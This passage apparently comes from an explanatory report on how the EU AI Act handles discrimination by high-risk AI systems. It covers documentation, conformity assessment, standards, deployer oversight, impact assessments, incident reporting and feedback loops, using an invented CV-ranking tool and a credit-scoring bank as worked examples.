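| Quality management system (Article 17) | Procedures for managing data, testing, reducing risks and reporting incidents | Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies | 10 years |
| Logs (Article 12) | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | Providers and deployers | 6 months |

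The firm must complete the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV requires the firm to describe its main design choices, its assumptions about the people the tool will assess, what the model optimises, and any trade-offs between the Act's requirements. If the firm accepted slightly lower accuracy to narrow the gap between men and women, the file should record that. The firm must also explain why its metrics suit the tool, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

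**Instructions for use.** The Act gives the retailer no general right to see the technical documentation, so the instructions are its main source of information about bias. Article 13 requires them to report the system's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". The provider of a recruitment tool would find it hard to justify leaving these figures out on the grounds that they would confuse customers. A recruiter who does not know that the tool overlooks qualified women has no reason to look for them further down the list.

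A **quality management system** is the set of written procedures by which the firm runs its development work. It must assign responsibilities, such as who can stop a release after a failed bias test. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules in financial services law, but not the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

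The CV tool must log events automatically, but Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. A useful log for the CV tool would contain the model version, each applicant's score, the cut-off and any CV that a recruiter added by hand. It would not show anyone's sex or ethnic origin, so the retailer would have to link it to other data to calculate selection rates by group. The Act requires the retailer to keep the logs for at least six months, and longer if the tool's purpose calls for it. A retailer that deletes them after six months may be unable to reconstruct a ranking when a rejected applicant sues.

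Small and medium-sized firms may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus also simplified documentation for small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the "small and medium-sized" category but have fewer than 750 employees and meet a financial limit. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that these companies face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller firms. The simplification applies only to the paperwork, so a firm with 40 employees must examine its data for bias just as a large one must. A form too short to show how the firm did this would be of little use to an inspector.

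### A sample entry on bias

Suppose the firm has corrected the labels in its archive, retrained the tool and tested it on 4,900 previously unused applications. The table shows invented extracts from two possible versions of the technical documentation.

| Subject | Adequate entry | Deficient entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranks applicants for shop and trainee-manager jobs at retail chains. About 16% of expected applicants are over 55. | Helps employers find the best talent. |
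| Data and labels | 40,000 applications from online portals, 4% of them from people over 55. Recruiters had rejected 240 of the 400 older applicants whom reviewers judged suitable. Reviewers then reassessed applicants of all ages by the same criteria, without seeing their ages. | 40,000 genuine applications, cleaned and checked for errors. |
| Metric and limit | True positive rate, because a qualified applicant whom the tool overlooks loses the chance of a job. The gap and its 95% confidence interval must lie within 5 points. Limit set on 4 October; testing began on 18 October. | Industry-standard fairness metrics. |
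| Men and women | The tool selected 960 of 1,200 qualified men (80%) and 790 of 1,000 qualified women (79%). Gap: 1 point (−2.4 to 4.4). Passes. Selection rates: 45% of all men, 38% of all women. | Overall accuracy is 85%. No significant bias found. |
| Women over 50 | The tool selected 73 of 100 qualified women over 50. Gap to qualified men: 7 points (−2 to 16). Not shown to be acceptable. No release before a larger test. | No entry. |
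| Ethnic origin | In 2,000 pairs of CVs that differed only in names and languages, average scores differed by 0.1 points out of 100 (−0.2 to 0.4). This test does not cover the effects of schools or postcodes, which the firm will examine with volunteers before release. | The tool does not process ethnic origin and therefore cannot discriminate. |
| Responsibility | The head of testing signed the report on 2 November. | Data team. |

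An assessor would object that the deficient version omits information Annex IV expressly requires. It has no metric for potentially discriminatory impacts, no accuracy figures for any group and no reference to a signed report. It also lacks dates, so nobody can tell whether the firm set its limits before it saw the results.

The information in the entry is not much help either. The overall accuracy figure could hide a gap between men and women as large as the one in the earlier version, and "no significant bias" may only mean that the test was too small to detect any. "Cleaned and checked" leaves out who decided which applicants were suitable. The claim about ethnic origin does not account for proxies.

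An assessor would have questions about the adequate version too. The retailer's recruiters read only the top 20% of CVs, and the extract gives no results for that cut-off. The firm should explain why it tolerates a gap of up to 5 points. Selection rates still differ by 7 points, mostly because the reviewers judged fewer women qualified, so an assessor might ask whether their criteria put women at a disadvantage. The larger test of women over 50 will need at least 310 qualified applicants from that group to meet the firm's own limit, and more if it finds any gap.

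### Who assesses the system

Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before sale. Article 43 determines who carries it out.

| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, credit, education and benefits | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications covering the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
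| Regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices | Generally a notified body, under the procedure in the product's own law |

The firm behind the CV tool therefore assesses itself. Annex VI sets out three steps:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk, data and accuracy.
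3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring it after sale, match the documentation.

The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the tool in the EU database. If it later modifies the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

**The Act does not generally require an independent bias audit.** The firm can hire an auditor, but nobody outside the firm has to test the CV tool or read its documentation before the retailer starts using it. Since 2023, New York City has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. That audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age.

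Recital 125 of the Act gives a practical reason for self-assessment. Professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but the risks here are of a different kind, so the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". This is a reasonable concern about capacity, because a certifier who knows how to test a lift may not know how to test a ranking for indirect discrimination, and a poor outside audit could give false reassurance. But self-assessment still involves a conflict of interest, because the firm chooses the metric, the tolerance and the test data, then decides whether it has passed, and a failure delays its own sales.

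A notified body also depends on fees from the companies it assesses, but Annex VII lets it check more than the provider's documents. It can examine the training, validation and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. An outside assessor of the CV tool, for instance, could have repeated the test at the cut-off that recruiters use. As a last resort, the notified body can inspect the trained model, including its parameters. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years.

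Standards determine whether a notified body must assess a biometric system. At present no cited standard covers the requirements on data, accuracy and risk, so the maker of a face-recognition search system would need a notified body to assess the system. Once standards cover all the requirements, a maker that follows them in full can do the assessment itself. If the standard on bias still lets makers choose their own tolerance, a maker could then decide both how much false matches may differ between ethnic groups and whether its system stays within that limit.

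### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

The Act states in general terms what a provider must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The Commission requests a standard, and CEN and CENELEC draft it through their joint committee, JTC 21. After a public consultation and a vote by the national standards bodies, the Commission reviews the text. If it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still rebut this presumption with evidence that the provider does not comply. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses other methods must describe them in its technical documentation.

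Only one of the four standards most relevant to bias has completed this process.

| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; the German consultation ended on 11 November |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Draft; public comment began in October |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Not yet final |

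CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Its legal effect is much narrower than CEN-CENELEC's claim in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything". It helps the firm behind the CV tool show that it has the procedures that Article 17 requires. It creates no presumption that the firm's data are representative or that a 5-point gap is acceptable, so a firm could follow every procedure, document its tool fully and still have an unfair tool.

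The standard may still help to prevent bias. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the consultation draft, defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, including the protection of fundamental rights. ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, also includes customers' expectations. The difference matters because a customer, such as a retailer, might be satisfied with a tool that reproduces its own prejudices. The draft also has an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, and its notes on verification mention the enforcement of those rights, which is the kind of work equality bodies do. But the annex is informative, so following it is optional, and the final text may differ.

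The European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, unsuitable for supporting Article 17 of the AI Act, because the standard uses a different concept of risk and has a different overall objective. A buyer should therefore not accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a supplier meets the Act.

The other standards are late partly because the drafts had defects. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and how they fitted together. The Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, which give the same presumption. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

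### Should private committees decide what counts as acceptable bias?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their earlier work for EU law mostly concerned product safety. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Engineers can measure how much weight a lift cable holds, and people largely agree that it should not break. There is no comparable agreement on how many more qualified women than men a recruitment tool may overlook.

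Parliament could hardly have set a single numerical threshold for hiring tools, credit scores and medical devices alike, so the details have to be worked out elsewhere. *Standardised bias?* acknowledges that standards bodies can revise their texts faster than legislators and involve technical experts. It also describes the risk that their standards will be either too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for such different systems. The committees arguably lack the authority to settle the moral questions themselves, and they may never reach a consensus if they seek one among groups with opposing interests.

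The European Commission's criteria for reviewing standards make a bias standard hard to write. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests, but it should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. A bias standard that set a maximum gap between groups would come close to interpreting discrimination law, for which the Court of Justice has never set a figure. The current draft lets the provider choose the maximum gap, which is the kind of choice the first criterion is meant to exclude.

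Critics also object to who sits on the committee. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 (Euronews, 2025) and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and only 9% civil society. The Commission cites a later questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The two figures can both be right, because the methods differed and an "independent" expert in one count may be a consultant in the other. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not whom the expert works for.

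Industry has a legitimate role, since software firms know what is technically feasible and will have to apply the standards. Other interests are also represented. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on inclusiveness, and Equinet, the network of equality bodies, takes part in the drafting. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year, and the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million, for their work on standards of all kinds. But the Commission concedes that such organisations struggle with the cost and length of the process. A large software company can more easily pay someone to attend meetings for several years.

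The drafting is also largely confidential. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies involved, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what. The public can comment on a draft during the consultation, but cannot find out which company proposed a clause or which alternatives the committee rejected. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted CEN and CENELEC to publish minutes and the experts' affiliations, and wanted consultants to name their clients.

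Two judgments support part of this case. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how the standards bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The Commission replies that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the second ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. On that reasoning, people can now demand access to EN 18286, but not to the draft standard on bias while it can still be changed.

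The Commission has also resisted applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standard-setting, because the rules would exclude the AI providers whose expertise the committee needs. This is a fair reason not to ban industry experts, but a much weaker reason not to disclose their employers, since disclosure would exclude nobody.

In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) wrote that it was "not responsible for the content" of standards and could only decide whether to endorse them. It has since emphasised its control. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote, and it can refuse to cite a deficient standard. After it cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object. These safeguards help to stop a standard that contradicts the Act, but they are less effective for judging how much bias a standard may allow, because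 the Act does not say how much is acceptable.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. On 25 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more open procedures, and made a series of suggestions.

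Two days later she publicised this request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission cannot simply rewrite the internal rules of private organisations. But it has some influence because it commissions the standards, helps to fund participants and decides which texts gain legal effect. The standard on bias is still in draft, so the Commission could use that influence before the committee settles the text.

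## Duties once the system is in use

From March 2028, when the invented retailer begins to rank real applicants, it shares the work on bias with the software firm. Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the retailer's duties as deployer, while Articles 72 and 73 require the firm to keep monitoring the tool while customers use it. The Omnibus left Article 26 unchanged but added it to the topics on which the Commission must issue guidelines. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission only announced that guidance on deployers' duties would follow.

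### Instructions and overseers

The retailer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the instructions for use. If the instructions limit the tool to shop and trainee-manager jobs and require recruiters to read some CVs from below the cut-off in each round, a branch breaches Article 26 by using the tool to choose warehouse managers or by skipping the extra reading. The firm's bias tests covered only the stated jobs, so the branch cannot rely on them when choosing warehouse managers.

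The retailer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 4, as amended by the Omnibus, companies now need only take measures to support AI literacy among staff in general, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. This does not lower the standard for overseers. Their authority matters as much as their training, because a recruiter who has to justify in writing every departure from the ranking, but never a decision to follow it, will probably follow it.

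Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But this rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do the most harm, if the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

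Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness of automation bias is enough, because a system's design and people's working conditions also cause it. A recruiter who has one afternoon to read 200 CVs may know about the bias and still follow the system's ranking.

### Do human reviewers correct discrimination or add to it?

Human oversight did not prevent discrimination in the largest European experiment, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests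 before fairness. The researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the system's advice.

Wilson and colleagues found much the same in an American experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs. Participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they followed its recommendations in up to 90% of cases.

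People can also follow a system selectively. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked volunteers to predict whether American defendants would commit offences or miss their court dates. Seeing a risk score led the volunteers to raise their estimates more for Black defendants and to lower them more for white ones. Human overseers who respond this way add discrimination that testing the scores alone would not detect.

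Evidence from real decisions points the other way. Cheng and colleagues studied an American child welfare agency in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the staff had followed the algorithm, the disparity between Black and white children in the share of reports investigated would have been 20%. The staff's own decisions reduced it to 9%. They had information about each case that the algorithm lacked, and they were free to disagree with it.

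Oversight therefore seems to work better when reviewers have independent information and real authority, but neither guarantees a fair result. Dutch officials had both when they chose which students to visit, and their choices added to the disparity. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, complained in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

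The recruiters using the CV tool read only the top 200 CVs, so they can turn down a weak candidate whom the tool ranked too high, but they never see the qualified woman in 350th place. In each round, the retailer could have them assess a random sample of lower-ranked CVs mixed with higher-ranked ones, without showing them the tool's scores. They would then form their own view before comparing it with the tool's ranking.

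### Input data, monitoring and logs

A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The retailer cannot control what applicants write, but it decides which applications reach the tool. If its shops never upload paper forms, which older applicants may use more often, the tool cannot rank the people who submit them. Comparing age groups among the online applicants would not reveal the omission.

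The retailer must also monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions for use. Article 26 does not expressly require the retailer to compare outcomes between groups, but without doing so it would be unlikely to notice most forms of bias. A comparison by ethnic origin would have to meet the conditions of Article 4a.

| Stage | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool puts them in the top 200 | 95 of 500 (19%) | 105 of 500 (21%) | 0.90 |
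| Recruiters invite them from that list | 32 of 95 (34%) | 48 of 105 (46%) | 0.74 |
| Both stages together | 32 of 500 (6.4%) | 48 of 500 (9.6%) | 0.67 |

Most of the difference arises after the tool has ranked people, so the firm would not find it by testing the rankings. The difference may still be due to chance, because a gap of 12 points among 200 people is only 1.7 standard errors. If the next round produced the same figures, the combined gap would be about 2.5 standard errors. The retailer should therefore combine the results of several rounds instead of judging each one separately.

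If the retailer has reason to think that the tool, used as instructed, may pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the firm or its distributor, as well as the market surveillance authority. In this example, suspending the tool would achieve little, because the recruiters are the more likely cause. The retailer would have to change how the recruiters select candidates, which discrimination law already requires.

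Banks can meet the general monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Those rules are largely about sound lending and risk control. A model that rejects too many creditworthy women may still be safe for the bank, so a lender that relies on its existing procedures should check that they cover discrimination.

Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but that may be too short to combine data from several recruitment rounds. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the tool runs on the firm's servers, the retailer needs a contract that gives it access to the logs.

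### Telling workers and applicants

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the workers it will affect. For the CV tool, this includes shop staff who can apply for the trainee-manager posts. Outside applicants are not yet workers, but the employer must inform them too, because Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

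A sentence on the application form would probably be enough notice. It doesn't have to mention the cut-off or the results of any bias test, so an applicant learns that a tool ranked her but not whether it ranks women lower. The notice is still useful because she needs to know about the tool before she can use other rights, such as the right to an explanation.

Public authorities must also check that the system is in the EU database, and must not use it if it is missing.

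### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Public bodies and private providers of public services must do this for every kind of Annex III system except those for critical infrastructure. Anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance, must do it as well.

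The retailer is normally exempt from the Article 27 assessment because it is a private company, sells ordinary goods and uses the tool for recruitment. A private hospital that provides a public service would have to assess the same tool, although its applicants face the same risk. The retailer would also need an assessment if it offered store credit and used AI to score customers. CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the assessment's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). Recruitment supports the criticism of scope, because the exemption depends on the type of employer and not on how a biased ranking affects applicants.

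The retailer will probably still need a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, because it profiles every applicant. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires the retailer to use the provider's instructions for that assessment, including any figures on how the tool performs for different groups.

A bank that scores borrowers will usually need both a data protection impact assessment and a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the original Article 27(4), the second was to complement the first. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council clarified that a deployer may refer to the data protection assessment or copy relevant parts of it. This avoids duplication, but the deployer still has the same questions to answer. A section on data security, for example, does not show whether the model rejects creditworthy women. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en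 xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, offers one way to combine the two assessments. It describes the project and the AI system once, then examines separately whether each assessment is necessary.

The Commission published its own draft template on 16 November 2026. According to its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the questions, which follow the order of Article 27(1), with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. An explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and deployers had until 4 December to volunteer to test the draft on one of their systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

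### A bank's assessment of its credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank buys a system that predicts whether applicants will repay a consumer loan. The table shows how the bank might complete the discrimination part of the assessment under the six points of Article 27(1). All the details are invented.

| Point | What the deployer must describe | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The process in which it will use the system | The system scores every application for a loan of up to €30,000. Staff decide, but have so far needed a manager's consent to approve a low score. |
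| (b) | Period and frequency of use | From January 2028, for about 30,000 applications a year. |
| (c) | People and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, particularly women, people over 65, ethnic minorities, and widows whose earlier loans were in their husband's name. |
| (d) | Specific risks of harm to them | In the provider's tests, the system rejected 12% of creditworthy women and 9% of creditworthy men. The provider gives no figures for ethnic origin, and the system uses postcodes. |
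| (e) | Human oversight | Trained credit officers review all rejections close to the threshold and can now approve a loan without a manager's consent. |
| (f) | Measures if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | The bank compares rejection rates by sex and age every month. A team outside the lending department handles complaints and can suspend the system. |

The bank can make the entry under (d) clearer by applying it to its own customers. If 10,800 creditworthy women apply each year, the system will wrongly reject 1,296 of them, 324 more than it would at the men's rate. The true number may be higher, because the test data cannot include women who would have repaid but never received a loan.

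The bank has reason to question the provider about the missing figures for ethnic origin before signing the contract. It could also ask for a version without postcodes and compare the two.

The bank must also decide how serious each risk is. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) sets out a method for EU-funded research projects. The method follows the AI Act but is not official guidance. It rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. Averaging would let faster decisions and better privacy for all customers offset the harm to the 324 rejected women in the overall result.

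Article 27(2) allows the bank to rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including one by the provider, but requires it to update its answers when circumstances change. A provider's general assessment would save work on points such as how the model functions, but it could not supply the number of women affected at this bank. The procedure is weak because Article 27 requires the bank only to notify the authority, not to obtain its approval. A private bank does not have to publish the assessment either, so the rejected applicants will probably never see it.

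### The provider's monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the firm to collect, document and analyse data on the CV tool's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements. The Council of the EU has explained that duties outside the postponed chapter, such as this one, may already apply but have no practical effect yet. No system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

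The firm depends on its customers for most of this data. Deployers must inform providers "where relevant", but Article 26 gives the firm no general right to regular figures on selection rates. It should therefore ask for them in the sales contract, as totals for each group. Pooling these totals can make the samples large enough. To check its own limit, the firm needed a test with at least 310 qualified women over 50. If each retailer has 40 such applicants in a recruitment round, eight retailers can supply enough, provided that reviewers assess all the applicants by the same criteria.

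The firm must set out its methods in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally going to impose a binding template, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. The European Parliament and Council wanted providers to be able to fit the plan to their organisation. That flexibility is sensible for a small firm, but it also makes it easier to write a plan that tracks crashes and overall accuracy but not differences between groups.

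### Serious incidents

Discrimination by a high-risk system can be a reportable "serious incident", because Article 3(49) of the Act defines the term to include breaches of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened as soon as the provider has established that the system caused it or probably did. The provider has at most 15 days to report, counted from when it (or, in some cases, the deployer) learns of the incident. The limit is two days for a "widespread infringement", which can include the same unlawful practice by one company in three member states at once.

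Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the duty covers only breaches that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods. The final guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but a page from Latvia's central bank, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, still listed it as a draft after the Omnibus had passed.

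The Act's definition does not include the words "large scale". The Commission added this condition to keep authorities from receiving reports that need no action. That is reasonable, but the Commission does not specify whether to measure scale at each of the provider's customers or across all of them. For example, a tool may disadvantage only five women at each of 200 small employers. Since the provider makes the report, it would be logical to count all its customers together.

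Gradual bias is harder to fit into the draft. Two of its three examples of reportable breaches concern systems that exclude people, and the third concerns a biometric system that frequently misidentifies them. None concerns a system that only lowers some people's scores. The draft also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as, among other things, a failure to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. If the firm documented that its tool finds 79% of qualified women and the true figure is 65%, that is a malfunction. But if it had documented 65% from the start, the tool would be working as described, and the firm could argue that nothing reportable had happened, even though the tool would miss the same share of qualified women.

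To report an incident, a provider must also recognise that a disparity breaks the law, and whether it is indirect discrimination depends on whether the deployer can justify it. Few providers will willingly report within 15 days that their customers have broken the law. A provider that never compares outcomes between groups may never become aware of an incident.

If the retailer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the firm, then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the firm, it must take over the reporting. The firm must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. The draft's examples are overwriting training data and modifying log files. A firm that wants to retrain its model quickly should therefore first save the old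 version, its data and its logs.

The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also pass reports about fundamental rights to the bodies that protect those rights, including equality bodies. Providers that already report incidents under equivalent rules for their sector must still report these cases. Since the Omnibus, reports on some systems go to the Commission's AI Office instead, mainly where the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it.

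### Feedback loops

A system can create the data that later appear to confirm its results. Suppose a benefits office serves two districts with 10,000 recipients each, and 5% of recipients in each district commit fraud. In the first year, the office happens to make 600 checks in district A and 400 in district B. It finds 30 cases in A and 20 in B, so A looks riskier. The table shows three ways to distribute the next 1,000 checks.

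| How the office distributes checks | Checks in A and B | Cases found | Honest people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to cases found | 600 and 400 | 30 and 20 | 570 and 380 |
| All to the "riskier" district | 1,000 and 0 | 50 and 0 | 950 and 0 |
| In proportion to cases found per check | 500 and 500 | 25 and 25 | 475 and 475 |

The first method preserves the imbalance indefinitely, because 60% of the checks produce 60% of the cases, which then justify 60% of the next checks. The second sends every check to A, so the office gets no evidence of fraud in B. An honest person in A now has a 10% chance of being checked, while one in B has none. If more members of an ethnic minority live in A, this puts them at a disadvantage that the fraud rates don't justify.

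Distributing checks in proportion to the cases found also exaggerates real differences. If the fraud rate were 5% in A and 6% in B, the ratio of A's checks to B's would shrink by a sixth each year. After ten years, B would receive about 80% of the checks because its fraud rate was one percentage point higher.

The third method avoids the loop by dividing the number of cases found by the number of checks. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign and colleagues proposed a related correction for police patrols, which gives less weight to crimes that officers discover in districts they visit more often. The office also needs to keep some random checks everywhere, because without any in B it could not calculate a rate there or notice if fraud increased.

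Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, through the system's design. They must also counter any feedback loops that remain. It is unclear whether this duty covers a model that stays fixed until the provider retrains it once a year. Article 10 would at least require the provider to examine the new training data. Neither article covers an office that uses a simple spreadsheet to distribute its checks, though the effect is the same.

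The CV tool could also develop a feedback loop. Recruiters read 200 CVs in each round, and the retailer's records list the other 800 applicants as "not invited". If the retailer retrains the tool on those records, it will treat 800 of the tool's own decisions as recruiters' judgements, even though recruiters never opened most of those CVs. The retailer should use the logs to separate unread applications from rejected ones, then either exclude the unread ones from the training data or have reviewers assess them.

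### Platform work and consumer credit

Two directives add duties in particular sectors, and their deadlines fell about a year before the AI Act's high-risk rules begin. Both take effect through national law, so the details vary by country.

Directive 2024/2831 on platform work, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement, covers companies that organise work such as deliveries and taxi rides through an app. It applies to automated monitoring and decision-making systems whether or not they use AI. Platforms may not process personal data to infer a worker's racial or ethnic origin. At least every two years, they must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how decisions made or supported by these systems affect people, including their equal treatment at work. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may mean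 changing the system or no longer using it. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

This goes further than the AI Act in one respect, because a platform has to examine what happened to real workers, while Article 26 requires the retailer to monitor its tool according to the provider's instructions. For example, a delivery company would have to check whether its app gives women fewer well-paid orders.

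Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which has applied since 20 November 2026, bans discriminatory lending conditions. It also prohibits lenders from using social networks or special categories of data, such as ethnic origin or health, to assess whether someone can repay. The prohibition concerns the assessment of a borrower, so it should not prevent a separate bias test under Article 4a. It does not cover sex or age, but the rules on discrimination do.

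If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention, give their own view and request a review of the decision. If the lender rejects the application, it must tell the consumer about the automated processing and how to contest the result. These rights are more useful to the 324 women at the invented bank than an impact assessment they cannot read, but only if the reviewer is willing to depart from the score.

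## How discrimination is discovered, proved and penalised

In spring 2028 a 54-year-old woman applies to the invented retailer for a trainee-manager post. She has twenty years of shop experience and a three-year gap when she cared for her father. The CV-ranking tool ranks her 350th out of 1,000 applicants, no recruiter opens her CV, and the retailer sends her a standard rejection. She knows from the application form that the retailer uses a ranking tool. She suspects it favours younger people and men, but she does not know her score, the cut-off or how other applicants fared.

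| Where she can turn | What she can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer, under Article 86 of the AI Act | An explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision | Covers only her own case |
| The retailer, under Article 15 of the GDPR | Her data, including her score, and the logic behind an automated decision | Covers only her own case |
| The market surveillance authority, under Article 85 of the AI Act | Possibly an investigation | No right to a decision |
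| The equality body | Advice, and possibly an inquiry or support in court | Powers vary by country |

### Asking for an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output, so the retailer cannot refuse on the ground that its recruiters made the decision. It applies to every Annex III use except critical infrastructure, but has no practical effect before December 2027.

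A good answer would tell the applicant that recruiters read only the top 200 CVs and that the gap in her employment lowered her score. But Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer and does not specify how detailed it must be. A retailer that does not understand its tool can do little more than repeat the supplier's instructions.

The GDPR gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, including the score. If the decision was automated within the meaning of Article 22, she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice has strengthened this right in two cases on credit scores.

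In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that only lenders made decisions, with its help. On that view, nobody would have had to explain the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

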